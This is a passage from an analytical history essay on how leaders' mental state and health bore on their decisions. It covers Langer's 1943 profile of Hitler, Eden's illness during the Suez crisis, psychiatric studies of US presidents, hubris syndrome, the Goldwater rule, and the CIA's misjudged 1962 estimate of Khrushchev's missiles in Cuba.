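In the spring of 1943 William Donovan, head of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer what motivated Hitler and what he might do if the war turned against him. Langer's team worked for eight months. Stein recounts in *Background to A Psychologial Profile of Adolph Hitler by Walter C Langer* that they interviewed people in the United States and Canada who had known Hitler, and collected more than 11,000 pages of extracts from these interviews and from printed sources. Their study was an early psychological profile made at a distance, a kind of work the CIA later took up.

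The team first agreed that Hitler was probably a "neurotic psychopath" and then rated each piece of evidence as more or less reliable according to how well it fitted that diagnosis, so the evidence they relied on could hardly contradict it. In *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler*, Langer admitted that his material was "extremely scant and spotty" and that he had filled the gaps from clinical experience with similar patients.

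Langer conceded that he had almost no facts about Hitler's childhood. In *Mein Kampf* Hitler describes a poor family with five children and a drunken, violent father, without saying that it is his own. Langer concluded that it was, partly because there had been five children in the Hitler home and the father drank, and partly because no patient with Hitler's traits had ever come from a peaceful household. He may have been right about the father, but his second reason depends on Hitler resembling those patients, which the analysis was supposed to establish.

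The descriptive chapters are more useful. Langer rejected the popular story that astrologers guided Hitler, because informants who knew him well called it absurd. He quoted a French diplomatic report that Hitler could no longer bear criticism or contradiction after his early successes. He also quoted Henderson, who had once been impressed by Hitler's logic but had the impression that he was growing steadily more unreasonable. Such testimony is directly relevant to what a leader's advisers dared to tell him, and readers can use it without accepting a theory of the unconscious.

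Langer ended his report by considering eight ways Hitler's career might finish. He did not rank them by likelihood, but he gave an opinion on each.

| Possible end | Langer's estimate |
|---|---|
| Natural death | A remote possibility |
| Flight to a neutral country | Extremely unlikely |
| Death in battle | A real possibility |
| Assassination | Possible, despite heavy protection |
| Insanity | Possible, but less likely with age |
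| Military revolt | Unlikely; a coup to seek peace "rather remote" |
| Capture | The most unlikely of all |
| Suicide | "The most plausible outcome" |

Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, and Langer became well known for predicting the suicide. Langer had good ordinary evidence for it. Hitler had often threatened suicide, despised the Kaiser for fleeing to Holland in 1918 and cared intensely about how he would be remembered. Langer also correctly predicted that Hitler would appear in public less as defeats mounted.

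Other forecasts were less accurate. Langer thought Hitler would probably retreat to his mountain and stage the most dramatic death he could. Hitler instead shot himself privately in a Berlin bunker, and German radio falsely reported that he had died in combat. In July 1944 army officers nearly killed Hitler and tried to seize power, which Langer had considered unlikely. Langer also warned that if a Jew assassinated Hitler, the extermination of all Jews in Germany and the occupied countries would follow. That extermination was already well under way when Langer wrote, and the Allied governments had publicly condemned it in December 1942.

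Langer did not believe that the report had influenced anyone's decisions. It correctly predicted Hitler's suicide, but according to The Conversation, this was largely irrelevant to the military strategy for defeating Germany.

### Illness and drugs

Langer thought Hitler was in fairly good health apart from a stomach complaint, which he took to be psychosomatic. Later researchers had the records of Hitler's physician, Theodor Morell, who injected him with vitamins, glucose and hormones, and from 1943 with an opioid. Hitler also developed a tremor that many neurologists attribute to Parkinson's disease.

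Most people who have studied this evidence do not think it explains his decisions. The psychiatrist Fritz Redlich, in a 1998 medical biography, found paranoid beliefs about Jews but concluded that Hitler knew what he was doing and chose to do it. The historian Henrik Eberle and the physician Hans-Joachim Neumann, who reviewed the medical records a decade later, also judged him responsible for his actions. The journalist Norman Ohler gives drugs a much larger role in Hitler's later conduct of the war, and historians have criticised him for overstating it. But even Ohler traces Hitler's aims to the years before Morell treated him.

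The dates also count against a medical explanation for Hitler's decisions in 1941. He announced his intention to attack the Soviet Union in July 1940 and signed the directive that December, long before the opioid injections began. He fell seriously ill with dysentery in August 1941, before he declared war on the United States, but he had already made his promise to Japan in April.

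## Eden and the Suez crisis, 1956: when a leader is ill

Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt in 1956. Illness is a more plausible explanation for his decisions than for Hitler's. Eden had a damaged bile duct, and during the crisis he ran high fevers and took sedatives and stimulants. He had to abandon the attack within days. Doctors and historians disagree about whether illness impaired his judgement or whether he judged badly for other reasons, as healthy leaders often do.

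### The injury, the fevers and the drugs

A London surgeon removed Eden's gall bladder on 12 April 1953 and injured the bile duct, perhaps severing it completely. Tebala and Nuzzo (2020), in *Iatrogenic Biliary Injury during Cholecystectomy*, report that one operation drained the leaking bile and that a surgeon in Boston joined the duct to the small intestine in June. The join gradually narrowed, which gave Eden repeated attacks of cholangitis, a painful infection of the bile ducts. He took pethidine (an opioid), barbiturates and amphetamines to control the symptoms.

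David Owen, who trained as a doctor before he became foreign secretary, made the fullest medical case against Eden's judgement in *The effect of Prime Minister Anthony Eden's illness on his decision-making during the Suez crisis* (2005). Morris (2006) reported in *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'* that Owen found a document the following year in which Eden's physician confirmed prescribing drinamyl, a tablet that combined an amphetamine with a barbiturate. The pharmacologist Malcolm Lader told Morris that people on drinamyl become disinhibited and act out of character, and that larger doses can make them paranoid.

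Nobody knows how much Eden took in October 1956. Owen points out that patients on such drugs often raise the dose without telling their doctors. The historian Hugh Thomas reported that Eden told a colleague he was "practically living on Benzedrine", another amphetamine. In a statement he wrote for the Cabinet when he resigned, Eden admitted to a considerable increase in both his drugs and the stimulants he needed to counteract them, but denied that they had affected his judgement that autumn.

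Eden's biographer D. R. Thorpe, who had access to the medical records, defends him. Goodhart (2003), in *The shadows of Suez*, a review of Thorpe's "friendly" biography, finds strong evidence in it that Eden stayed quite calm during the crisis and was not dependent on drugs. Thorpe wrote before Owen found the drinamyl document, though a prescription does not prove dependence. Eden's calm does not rule out a drug effect either, since a stimulant can make a man overconfident without making him visibly agitated.

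The dates help to show which of Eden's decisions illness might explain and which it probably cannot. Eden told President Eisenhower on 27 July 1956 that Britain must be ready to use force against Egypt as a last resort. His worst fever of the crisis came ten weeks later, when he entered hospital on 5 October with a temperature that reached 106°F (41°C). He left on 8 October. On 14 October French envoys brought him the plan for a secret agreement with Israel, and he embraced it. The fever cannot have caused Eden's hostility to Egypt's president, but it might have influenced how he chose to act against him.

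Tebala and Nuzzo go much further. They suggest that the drugs could have affected Eden's perception of reality, and they call the surgical injury the ultimate reason for more than 3,000 casualties. The medical evidence can't support that conclusion, because it concerns only Eden, and other people also wanted the war.

### Why Eden attacked

President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956, after Britain and the United States withdrew their offer to help pay for the Aswan Dam. More than two-thirds of Western Europe's oil came through the canal, and Britain had six weeks' supply in reserve. Eden feared that Nasser would unite the Arab states and threaten to cut off the rest of the region's oil.

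Eden wanted to bring Nasser down, not just recover the canal. He told Field Marshal Montgomery that the aim was "to knock Nasser off his perch". Anthony Nutting, a Foreign Office minister who resigned over Suez, recalled Eden shouting down the telephone that he wanted Nasser "destroyed". Nutting had reason to portray Eden as unbalanced, but Eden's remark to Montgomery points to the same goal.

Eden compared Nasser to the dictators of the 1930s. He had resigned as foreign secretary in February 1938 over Chamberlain's approach to Mussolini, and in 1956 he complained that people trusted Nasser almost as much as others had once trusted Hitler. In the terms of the worked example, the comparison sharply lowered the value of leaving things alone. If the alternative to war now is a bigger war against a stronger dictator later, even a poor chance of success is worth taking. But this reasoning works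 only if Nasser's aims resembled Hitler's, and Eden largely assumed that they did. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, drew the same comparison in Parliament that August but later opposed the invasion. Bogdanor (2015), in *The Suez Crisis, 1956*, calls it the only major military engagement of the century that the official opposition opposed.

Gresham College's *Leadership and Change*, a lecture on post-war prime ministers, raises the possibility that Eden was a realist who knew how weak Britain had become, and was not driven by hubris or illness. On that view, he gambled because he expected Britain's position to keep getting worse, much like the declining state in Fearon's model.

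By October Eden still had no pretext for using force, but the French plan supplied one. Israel would invade Egypt, and Britain and France would order both sides to stop. When Egypt refused, they would send in troops to separate the combatants and occupy the canal. Representatives of the three governments signed a secret agreement at Sèvres, outside Paris, on 24 October. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French troops landed a week later. In December Eden lied to the House of Commons, saying he had not known in advance about the Israeli attack.

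The plan was a poor way to remove Nasser, even if the army did everything Eden asked of it. It relied mostly on Eden's hope that a quick and humiliating defeat would make Egyptians rise up against their president. When Nutting pointed out that Britain had no alternative government ready, Eden apparently answered that he didn't give a damn if there was anarchy in Egypt.

### Washington and the pound

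Eden's most damaging mistake was misjudging how the United States would react. Goodhart writes that the British expected Eisenhower, who faced an election on 6 November, to express only mild disapproval. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, had met Eisenhower on 25 September and assured Eden that the Americans would not oppose an attempt to topple Nasser.

Eden preferred that second-hand report to Eisenhower's own words. The president had told him that American opinion would not support a military solution, and had warned that "the eventual price might become far too heavy". If Eden had heard only the report, his belief would have been an honest miscalculation. When Nutting suggested consulting the Americans in October, Eden refused to ask again, saying that the matter had nothing to do with them. He would have had little to lose by asking if he had been confident of their consent,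 so his refusal suggests that he suspected they would object, and his belief looks motivated.

Eden also misjudged how the crisis looked from Washington. Well over half of Britain's oil came through the canal, but only about 15 percent of America's did. Eisenhower did not think Nasser was a serious threat to the West, and he worried that humiliating Egypt would push Arab countries towards Moscow.

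Britain needed American help because it was defending a fixed exchange rate with limited reserves of gold and dollars. Economists who later studied the daily exchange-rate data found that markets had begun to doubt the pound's official floor as early as July. The blogger eoinaldo, in *A War on Two Fronts*, gives the losses of reserves:

| 1956 | Fall in reserves |
|---|---|
| September | $57 million |
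| October | $84 million |
| November | $279 million |

The blog dates the last loss, $279 million, to the first few days of November, but that figure is usually given for the whole month. Macmillan asked Washington and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for support, but both refused. The IMF (2001) counts Suez as the first international crisis it was drawn into.

Macmillan, who had been one of the attack's keenest supporters, now threatened to resign unless Eden called a ceasefire. Eden considered carrying on, but the commander in Egypt told him that securing the whole canal could take six more days. The fighting stopped just after midnight on 7 November, with British and French forces holding 23 of the canal's 120 miles.

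Eden does better than his reputation suggests on the fourth question, whether he revised his decision when the evidence changed. Although he was still ill and taking drugs, he called off the operation within about two days of the landings, once he understood the consequences. Afterwards he admitted no error and told Conservative backbenchers that he would never apologise.

### Healthy people who chose the same plan

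Analysts can test a medical explanation by checking whether healthy people with much the same information made the same choice. If they did, illness is not needed to explain it. Macmillan was healthy and misread Eisenhower after meeting him in person. Goodhart writes that most of the Cabinet shared Eden's belief that Britain's economic survival depended on overthrowing Nasser by force. The whole Cabinet learned of the plan on 23 October, according to papers the government released in 1987. A thesis, *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis*, finds that many senior ministers took part in the collusion and argues that Cabinet government still functioned. In 1958, The Spectator called it "unfair and ridiculous" to blame Suez on Eden's illness when his colleagues were collectively responsible.

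The French went further than the British ministers, because the plan was theirs. Guy Mollet, the prime minister, was not on Eden's tablets.

This is good evidence that a healthy person could have chosen the attack. It is weaker evidence that a healthy Eden would have, because his colleagues did not decide independently of him. Eden chose whom to consult, and he did not officially ask the attorney general, who thought an attack unlawful. Goodhart lists others who were doubtful or hostile: the Foreign Office's legal adviser, many of its senior officials, the minister of defence and the head of the navy. The agreement of ministers after Eden had kept the doubters at a distance is not a reliable guide to what he would have decided in good health. If drugs or exhaustion made him impatient with objections, his illness might have affected the Cabinet's decision too.

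Eden did not control what the French knew, so their choice is a better comparison in that respect. But France was fighting a rebellion in Algeria that Nasser supported, and it had no international reserve currency to defend, so the same plan could be a reasonable gamble for Mollet and a bad one for Eden.

Eden in 1956 can also be compared with Eden in earlier years. Morris reports Owen's belief that a healthy Eden would never have considered the attack. Eden's earlier caution as a diplomat gives this some support. In 1954 he refused to support an American air strike in Indochina, fearing it would lead to a world war, and agreed to withdraw British troops from the canal zone. Goodhart writes that Eden's reputation soared that year. But Eden had already suffered the surgical injury by then and was often ill. Owen could answer that Eden took more drugs later, as Eden confirmed in his resignation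 statement. But in 1956 Eden also had more power, a harder problem and a restless party, and any of these might explain the change.

It is unclear from the record whether Eden would have decided differently if he had been well. But he discounted a strong warning from Eisenhower, and that was a fault of judgement whatever caused it.

### Mental illness in American presidents

Single cases leave this kind of doubt, so psychiatrists have looked for patterns across many leaders. *Mental Illness in U.S. Presidents Between 1776 and 1974* (2006), by Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz of Duke University, compared biographical material on the first 37 presidents with standard diagnostic criteria. Eighteen of them, or 49 percent, met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, according to Duke Today's *old paper presidential mental health gets new attention* (2018). The researchers thought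 this was in line with national rates, according to the BBC's *The mental rigours of being US president*. About a quarter of the presidents met the criteria for depression, including James Madison and Woodrow Wilson.

Ten presidents, or 27 percent, had symptoms in office. History News Network's *Presidents & Their Medical Conditions* reports that in most of those cases the researchers judged that the disorder "probably impaired job performance". Franklin Pierce saw his son die in a railway accident just before his inauguration, and associates said he was no longer the man who had campaigned. The researchers linked the drift of William Howard Taft's presidency to overeating under stress, which led to obesity and sleep apnoea.

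The design limits what we can conclude from these figures. Biographers know how a presidency turned out, and may look harder for signs of melancholy in a president who failed. The psychiatrists judged both the illness and the impairment from those biographies. They also rated whole presidencies, and did not test whether ill presidents made worse decisions than healthy ones facing similar problems. Even if illness made no difference, we would expect presidents who were ill in office to have made about a quarter of the disastrous decisions, because they were about a quarter of the presidents.

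In History News Network's *West Wing Blues*, Davidson himself takes the findings as evidence that people with depression or other mental problems can "still function at a presidential level, if not at their best".

A diagnosis describes symptoms that may come and go over years, but a leader decides on particular days with particular advice. To blame the illness, an analyst has to show that the symptoms were present at the time and that they distorted a specific belief or step in the reasoning. The psychiatrists thought Ulysses Grant had social anxiety, for example. That might explain why a man avoids making speeches, but it explains little about how he weighs the odds of a war.

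Owen's account of John F. Kennedy shows how hard it is to establish a link between a leader's illness and his decisions. Kennedy had severe back pain and Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. Owen connects the failed Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961 with Kennedy's badly coordinated treatment, which included amphetamines, steroids and injections of a local anaesthetic. By the missile crisis of October 1962, a specialist had taken control of the treatment, and Owen connects this change with Kennedy's much better performance.

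The strategist Lawrence Freedman (2011), in *Mental states and political decisions*, thinks a simpler explanation is enough. Kennedy inherited the Bay of Pigs plan and failed to question the CIA and the military properly about it. That failure made him far more careful with advice the next time. Both explanations fit the two events, but Freedman's has the advantage of referring to things Kennedy is known to have done differently. Freedman accepts that Kennedy was in pain and not at his best when he met the Soviet leader in Vienna in June 1961, but finds no evidence of wild or eccentric decisions.

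Freedman takes the medical explanation more seriously for the Shah of Iran, who was dying of cancer when unrest spread through the country in 1978. The Shah worried about his legacy and wavered between concessions and a crackdown. A healthy man might have coped better, but Freedman doubts that the Shah had any good options left after years of poor decisions, many of which he made when he was well.

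### Hubris syndrome

In 2009 Owen and Davidson proposed that power can itself bring on a disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 behaviours, including excessive self-confidence, contempt for others and disproportionate concern for image. Seven of the 14 are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder. Five do not appear in the criteria for any personality disorder:

- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation
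- using the royal "we"
- being certain that history or God will vindicate one
- acting restlessly and impulsively
- letting moral rectitude override practicality, cost or outcome

A leader meets the criteria for the diagnosis if he shows any three of the 14 symptoms, including at least one of these five. The behaviour should appear only after he has held substantial power for some time, and it usually fades when he loses that power. A history of major depression rules out the diagnosis. Owen's examples include David Lloyd George, who took over the work of other ministers in his last years as prime minister.

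The threshold for the syndrome is low. A prime minister meets it if he refers to himself as "we", cares too much about his image and is too sure of himself. Of the 364 ways to choose three behaviours from the 14, 280 include at least one of the five and so meet the threshold. Two leaders can therefore both have the syndrome without sharing any behaviours.

Freedman objects that many of the criteria are matters of opinion. People often judge whether self-confidence was "excessive" by how things turned out. Margaret Thatcher took an enormous gamble when she sent a fleet to recapture the Falkland Islands in 1982. It succeeded, and people remember her as resolute, but Freedman thinks they would still be debating her recklessness if it had failed. The list also includes losing contact with reality and incompetence in policy-making. An analyst who uses a disastrous decision as evidence of these,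 and then uses the syndrome to explain the decision, is arguing in a circle.

The psychiatrist Seamus MacSuibhne rejects the medical framing and regards leaders who grow out of control as a political problem. Much of what Owen describes has a political explanation. Freedman notes that supreme power isolates a leader from the effects of his decisions and encourages advisers to flatter him, and Stalin's treatment of his intelligence chiefs is an extreme example. Owen said it did not really matter whether the syndrome turned out to be a separate diagnosis or a form of narcissistic personality disorder. It may well be useful to colleagues as a list of warning signs, but it does little to explain why a leader made a given choice.

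### Ghaemi's case for illness

According to NAMI (2016), an American mental health charity, the psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi argued in *A First-Rate Madness* (2011) that living with a mental health condition partly prepares leaders to perform well in a crisis. In his view, depression makes people more realistic and empathetic, and mild mania makes them more creative and resilient. He contrasted Winston Churchill, who had periods of depression and saw early what Hitler was, with Chamberlain, who was mentally healthy and failed to see it.

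The claim about realism comes partly from a 1979 experiment in which the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control pressing a button gave them over a light. When the students had no control, the mildly depressed ones were sometimes more accurate than the others, who thought they had some. But in 2022 Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger samples and did not reproduce the effect.

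Ghaemi's historical argument has a selection problem because he chose famous leaders whose records he already knew. A fair test would start with everyone who faced a comparable crisis and compare the ill with the well. Churchill was right about Hitler, but he had been badly wrong about other things, and plenty of people without depression also distrusted Hitler in 1938. Still, Ghaemi's examples count against the assumption that a mentally ill leader must reason badly.

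### The Goldwater rule

American psychiatrists have a rule against offering such opinions about living people. It goes back to the 1964 presidential election, when the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said no, 657 said yes and 571 said they did not know enough to answer. The magazine printed many of their comments, including diagnoses by psychiatrists who had never met Goldwater. He lost the election, sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

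Only a fifth of the psychiatrists had replied, and those with strong feelings about Goldwater were presumably the most likely to reply. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what people now call the Goldwater rule. It lets members discuss psychiatric questions in general, but makes it unethical to give a professional opinion about a public figure without examining the person and getting permission to speak.

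The rule's defenders doubt that anyone can diagnose reliably from a distance. WGBH's *The president is a "narcissist"* (2017) interviewed the psychiatrist Ken Duckworth during the arguments over Donald Trump. He said a doctor should spend an hour and a half with someone before making a diagnosis. He also suspected that many of the professionals speaking out had a political agenda, and thought that labelling an opponent as ill doesn't help in a disagreement. Others fear that diagnoses made from a distance stigmatise patients and make people less willing to trust psychiatrists.

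Critics answer that an interview is not always better evidence. A leader can hide symptoms more easily for an hour and a half than through years of speeches and in front of hundreds of witnesses. Governments commission profiles at a distance anyway, as the Office of Strategic Services did with Hitler. Some psychiatrists also believe they have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous leader. The critics' strongest argument is that voters could not count on a leader's own doctors to inform them, since Kennedy concealed his Addison's disease and the British public did not know what Eden was taking.

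Secrecy about leaders' health is a good reason to require independent medical examinations, but it doesn't make a diagnosis without one trustworthy. The psychiatrists who answered *Fact* had no access to Goldwater's medical records either. Colleagues and reporters can still describe what they see, such as a prime minister who hardly sleeps or refuses to consult his main ally. That evidence is directly relevant to his decisions whether or not he has a disorder.

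## Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba, 1962: a gamble the analysts ruled out

In September 1962 American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because the risk was greater than its leaders normally took. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had approved the deployment in May, and the first missiles had already arrived. The analysts thought Khrushchev was too sensible to take that risk, which is roughly what Stalin had thought about Hitler before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

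### The estimate of 19 September

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959 and allied himself with Moscow. In April 1961 exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow him. In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began unloading large quantities of arms there, and in late August a U-2 spy plane photographed sites for surface-to-air missiles, which shoot down aircraft. American officials wanted to know whether missiles that could hit U.S. cities would follow.

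In Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the intelligence agencies jointly concluded that the Soviets were mainly trying to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. An offensive base, they reasoned, might provoke the intervention Moscow wanted to prevent. The agencies accepted that medium- and intermediate-range missiles would give the Soviets "considerable military advantage", but thought a submarine base was more likely. Either, they wrote, would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and show a much greater willingness to take risks. They were less sure about light bombers and short-range missiles, which Moscow could describe as defensive.

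In *Blundering on the brink*, the historians Radchenko and Zubok reconstruct the operation from Soviet documents, some of which the Russian defence ministry released in 2022. They write that the cargo ship *Omsk* had brought six R-12 missiles to the port of Casilda ten days before the estimate. An R-12 could reach Washington from Cuba. On 14 October a U-2 photographed the launch sites under construction.

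### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that drafted the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), a then-secret article, he admitted that the estimate's conclusion was wrong but defended the reasoning.

Part of Kent's defence was that the analysts had no good evidence of missiles. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba and found eight that might relate to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of these should have made the analysts stop and think, but none had reached them by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong, so the analysts had reason to doubt new sightings.

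But there was little evidence partly because nobody had looked in the right places. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, worried about losing a U-2, and the government restricted the flights. On 4 October the CIA's director, John McCone, told officials that no plane had covered western Cuba for over a month, as he recorded in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*.

Kent's staff lacked direct evidence, so they reasoned from past Soviet behaviour. Moscow had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises. The analysts also assumed that Soviet leaders knew how furious Americans were about Castro. When they asked whether Moscow would take such a risk, especially in Cuba, Kent wrote that the pattern of Soviet policy "shouted out its negative". He explained the failure this way: "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He thought no method could predict exactly when an opponent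 would make one. He found some vindication in the outcome, because the United States had reacted as strongly as his staff expected and Khrushchev had backed down.

Kent's staff were right about how Americans would react but wrong about what Khrushchev would do. They judged the gamble by their own estimate of the odds, when they needed to work out how Khrushchev thought Americans would react. Assuming that a leader will act sensibly lets analysts predict what he will do given certain aims and beliefs, but it doesn't help them find out what those aims and beliefs are.

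Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a critique in the CIA's own journal, found no sign that anyone had tested the assumption that Moscow understood American anger. Smith writes that Kent's staff imagined the Soviet leader as a "Russian-speaking Western rational actor". They thought missiles would provoke an invasion, but Khrushchev calculated that the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles were working. Kent conceded that his staff had not considered that the Soviets might want long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent.

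Even in 1964, Kent probably misjudged how Khrushchev saw the United States. He speculated that Moscow thought American resolve had weakened after the Bay of Pigs and the building of the Berlin Wall. But Smith, following the historian John Lewis Gaddis, writes that Khrushchev thought the United States was aggressive and feared that it would invade Cuba.

Kent had little patience with critics who told him to see the world through Soviet eyes, which he compared to telling pastry cooks about wheat flour. He described an intelligence service that had set up a mock Kremlin staff, including some former Communists, who produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" that no actual Soviet leader would have looked at. He had a point, since the analysts already knew they should take the Soviet view and believed they were doing so. They had also correctly seen that Moscow feared for Castro's safety, but they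 failed to ask what else Khrushchev might do about that fear.

A single wrong forecast does not prove that the reasoning was bad. If the chance of missiles was one in ten, "unlikely" was the right word, and an analyst who used it would still be wrong one time in ten. Kent was right that a list of every terrible thing an enemy might do is of little use to a president. But a one-in-ten chance of nuclear missiles near Florida is high enough to matter. The analysts could have stated that their conclusion depended on Khrushchev understanding the American mood, and they could have pressed for flights over the areas that nobody had photographed. Kent's rule is a fair excuse for thinking the missiles unlikely, but I would not use it to excuse the failure to examine that assumption about Khrushchev.

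### Why McCone expected missiles

McCone suspected missiles before anyone had photographed them. He first raised the possibility on 10 August, at a meeting about the next phase of the American covert campaign against Castro. His main clue was the air defences. On 10 September he cabled from his honeymoon in France that he could not explain their cost unless they were meant to hide something like medium-range missiles from American planes. He had seen American missiles in Britain and Italy, and could imagine the Soviets having a unit ready within hours of clearing a site. After reading the estimate, he replied that a base in Cuba would give the Soviets a strong "trading position" in other disputes, so they might take an unexpected risk to get one.

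His analysts answered that there were more reasonable explanations for the air defences, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the cables. Both sides could have been reasoning well. Suppose an analyst gave missiles a chance of 0.1 before the air defences appeared, and thought such defences were three times as likely if missiles were going to follow as if they were not. The odds of missiles would then rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a chance of 0.25. Missiles would still be unlikely, but the case for sending a plane to look would be much stronger.

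McCone got some things wrong. On 7 September he suspected the Soviets might send portable short-range missiles. He also expected the air defences to keep American planes away, but the U-2 that found the launch sites met no resistance. Smith cites one scholarly study that found no general lesson in McCone's dissent, and one good hunch is weak evidence of a better method. Still, McCone considered what Moscow stood to gain as well as what it risked, and he pushed for the flights that could settle the question.

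### What Khrushchev wanted and believed

In the autumn of 1962 the United States had more than 150 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union perhaps 20 to 40, though counts vary. The Soviet Union had many more shorter-range missiles, but they could reach the United States only from nearby. The plan that Khrushchev's generals drew up on 24 May called for sending 36 R-12s and 24 longer-range R-14s to Cuba, according to Radchenko and Zubok. Five regiments with eight launchers each would let Khrushchev at least double the number of missiles he could fire at the United States in a first salvo. He had tolerated American missiles in Turkey and Italy, within range of the Soviet Union, and expected the Americans to tolerate his in Cuba.

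He also wanted to protect Castro. On 21 May the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed how to help Cuba "remain firm", according to the notes in the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962). Khrushchev proposed stationing nuclear missiles there secretly and announcing them afterwards, and called this "an offensive policy". On 22 October, as he waited for President Kennedy to speak on television, he told his colleagues that "we wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA vis-à-vis Cuba" (*Presidium Protocol 60*, 1962). By then he had a reason to make the plan sound defensive, so the May notes are better evidence of his motives. His fear for Cuba was reasonable, given the Bay of Pigs and the covert campaign that followed it.

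Historians weigh these motives differently. Smith treats the missile balance as secondary to the defence of Cuba. Radchenko and Zubok put more weight on Khrushchev's resentment of unequal treatment and his fear that China would use the loss of Cuba to challenge his leadership of world communism.

The evidence that Berlin was a motive is weaker. Khrushchev had been trying since 1958 to get Western troops out of West Berlin, and missiles in Cuba might have given him leverage, as McCone's remark about a trading position implies. Berlin was on the Presidium's agenda on 22 October, but it does not appear in the notes from 21 May. Those notes fill less than a page, so the omission does not rule out Berlin as a motive.

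For the plan to work, the missiles had to stay hidden until they were ready, and Kennedy then had to accept them. If Khrushchev put the chance of each at 0.8, his estimate of the overall chance of success would have been 0.64, above the threshold of 0.4 in the worked example. But if the chance of secrecy was really 0.3, the overall chance was only 0.24, which is below the threshold.

Khrushchev believed the missiles could be kept secret because Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had visited Cuba in disguise and reported that palm trees would hide them. In June, when a military adviser began to warn Khrushchev that U-2s would detect the missiles, the defence minister kicked the adviser under the table. In July Igor Statsenko, the general in charge of the missile division, flew over the sites and saw that the palms could not hide the missiles, because they stood 40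 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. Statsenko's team told their superiors, but Radchenko and Zubok find that the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. The Soviet commander in Cuba twice asked to move some of the sites, and Moscow refused both times.

Judged by his aims, Khrushchev looks reasonably rational, and his plan served those aims if his beliefs were true. But his belief that the missiles could be kept secret was motivated, because the officers who knew better were afraid to correct him or could not reach him. Kent had guessed that an "aberrant faction" in Moscow was behind the decision, but according to the records, Khrushchev proposed it himself and got 15 other senior leaders to sign the plan. He also had a chance to reconsider in September, when Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba, but he went ahead.

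### The retreat

Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October. That night Khrushchev told the Presidium that an American attack and a Soviet response "could escalate into a large-scale war". He considered letting his troops use short-range nuclear weapons against an airborne assault, but the defence minister advised waiting. By the next morning the Presidium had decided to turn back most of the Soviet ships still heading for Cuba. It also ordered the commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow.

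According to the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), Khrushchev said on 25 October that the Soviet Union might have to dismantle the missiles, and that in return the Americans should promise not to attack Cuba. He reasoned that if the Soviets fired, the Americans would fire too. He could already hit the United States from Soviet territory, he said, and "the future depends not on Cuba but on our country".

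Two days later Khrushchev thought an invasion less likely, and he now also wanted the Americans to give up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, according to the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962). But he said that "we should not be obstinate". He asked whether the Soviet leaders had made a mistake, and left the answer for later. On 28 October he agreed to dismantle the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

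This is good evidence on the fourth question, whether a leader revises when the evidence changes. Khrushchev lowered his demands when war looked close and raised them when it looked less likely, as we would expect of someone weighing consequences. He also put the survival of the Soviet Union above the missiles. The notes are especially useful because they record his reasons before he knew how the crisis would end. They show that threats and offers could influence him, which is what Kennedy most needed to know, though they don't make his decision in May a careful one.

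Castro's letter of 26 October frightened Khrushchev further. Castro expected an American attack within days. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must not let them be the first to use nuclear weapons. Khrushchev took this as a request to strike first. "We were completely aghast", he told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October, according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). He pointed out that Cuba would be the first to vanish in a nuclear war. In a note he dictated the same day, he wondered whether Castro had gone temporarily mad or simply had no brains.

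Castro later denied having proposed a nuclear strike. But even if his letter did propose one, as Khrushchev thought, the proposal followed from beliefs that Khrushchev did not share. If an invasion was bound to lead to nuclear war, Cuba was lost anyway, and striking first might at least save more of the Soviet Union. On this view, Castro's mistake was to treat nuclear war as inevitable while Khrushchev could still prevent it. On 25 October Khrushchev had already proposed withdrawing the missiles, so the letter cannot have given him the idea, but it probably made him hurry.

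### Thompson's advice and McNamara's rule

Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador in Moscow, knew Khrushchev well and had stayed at his house. By 27 October Kennedy had two messages from Khrushchev. The first offered to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, and the second also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy doubted that he could get the missiles out of Cuba on the first terms, but Thompson disagreed. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, recalled him saying that "Khrushchev's gotten himself in one hell of a fix". Thompson thought Khrushchev would accept a settlement that let him say he had saved Cuba from invasion.

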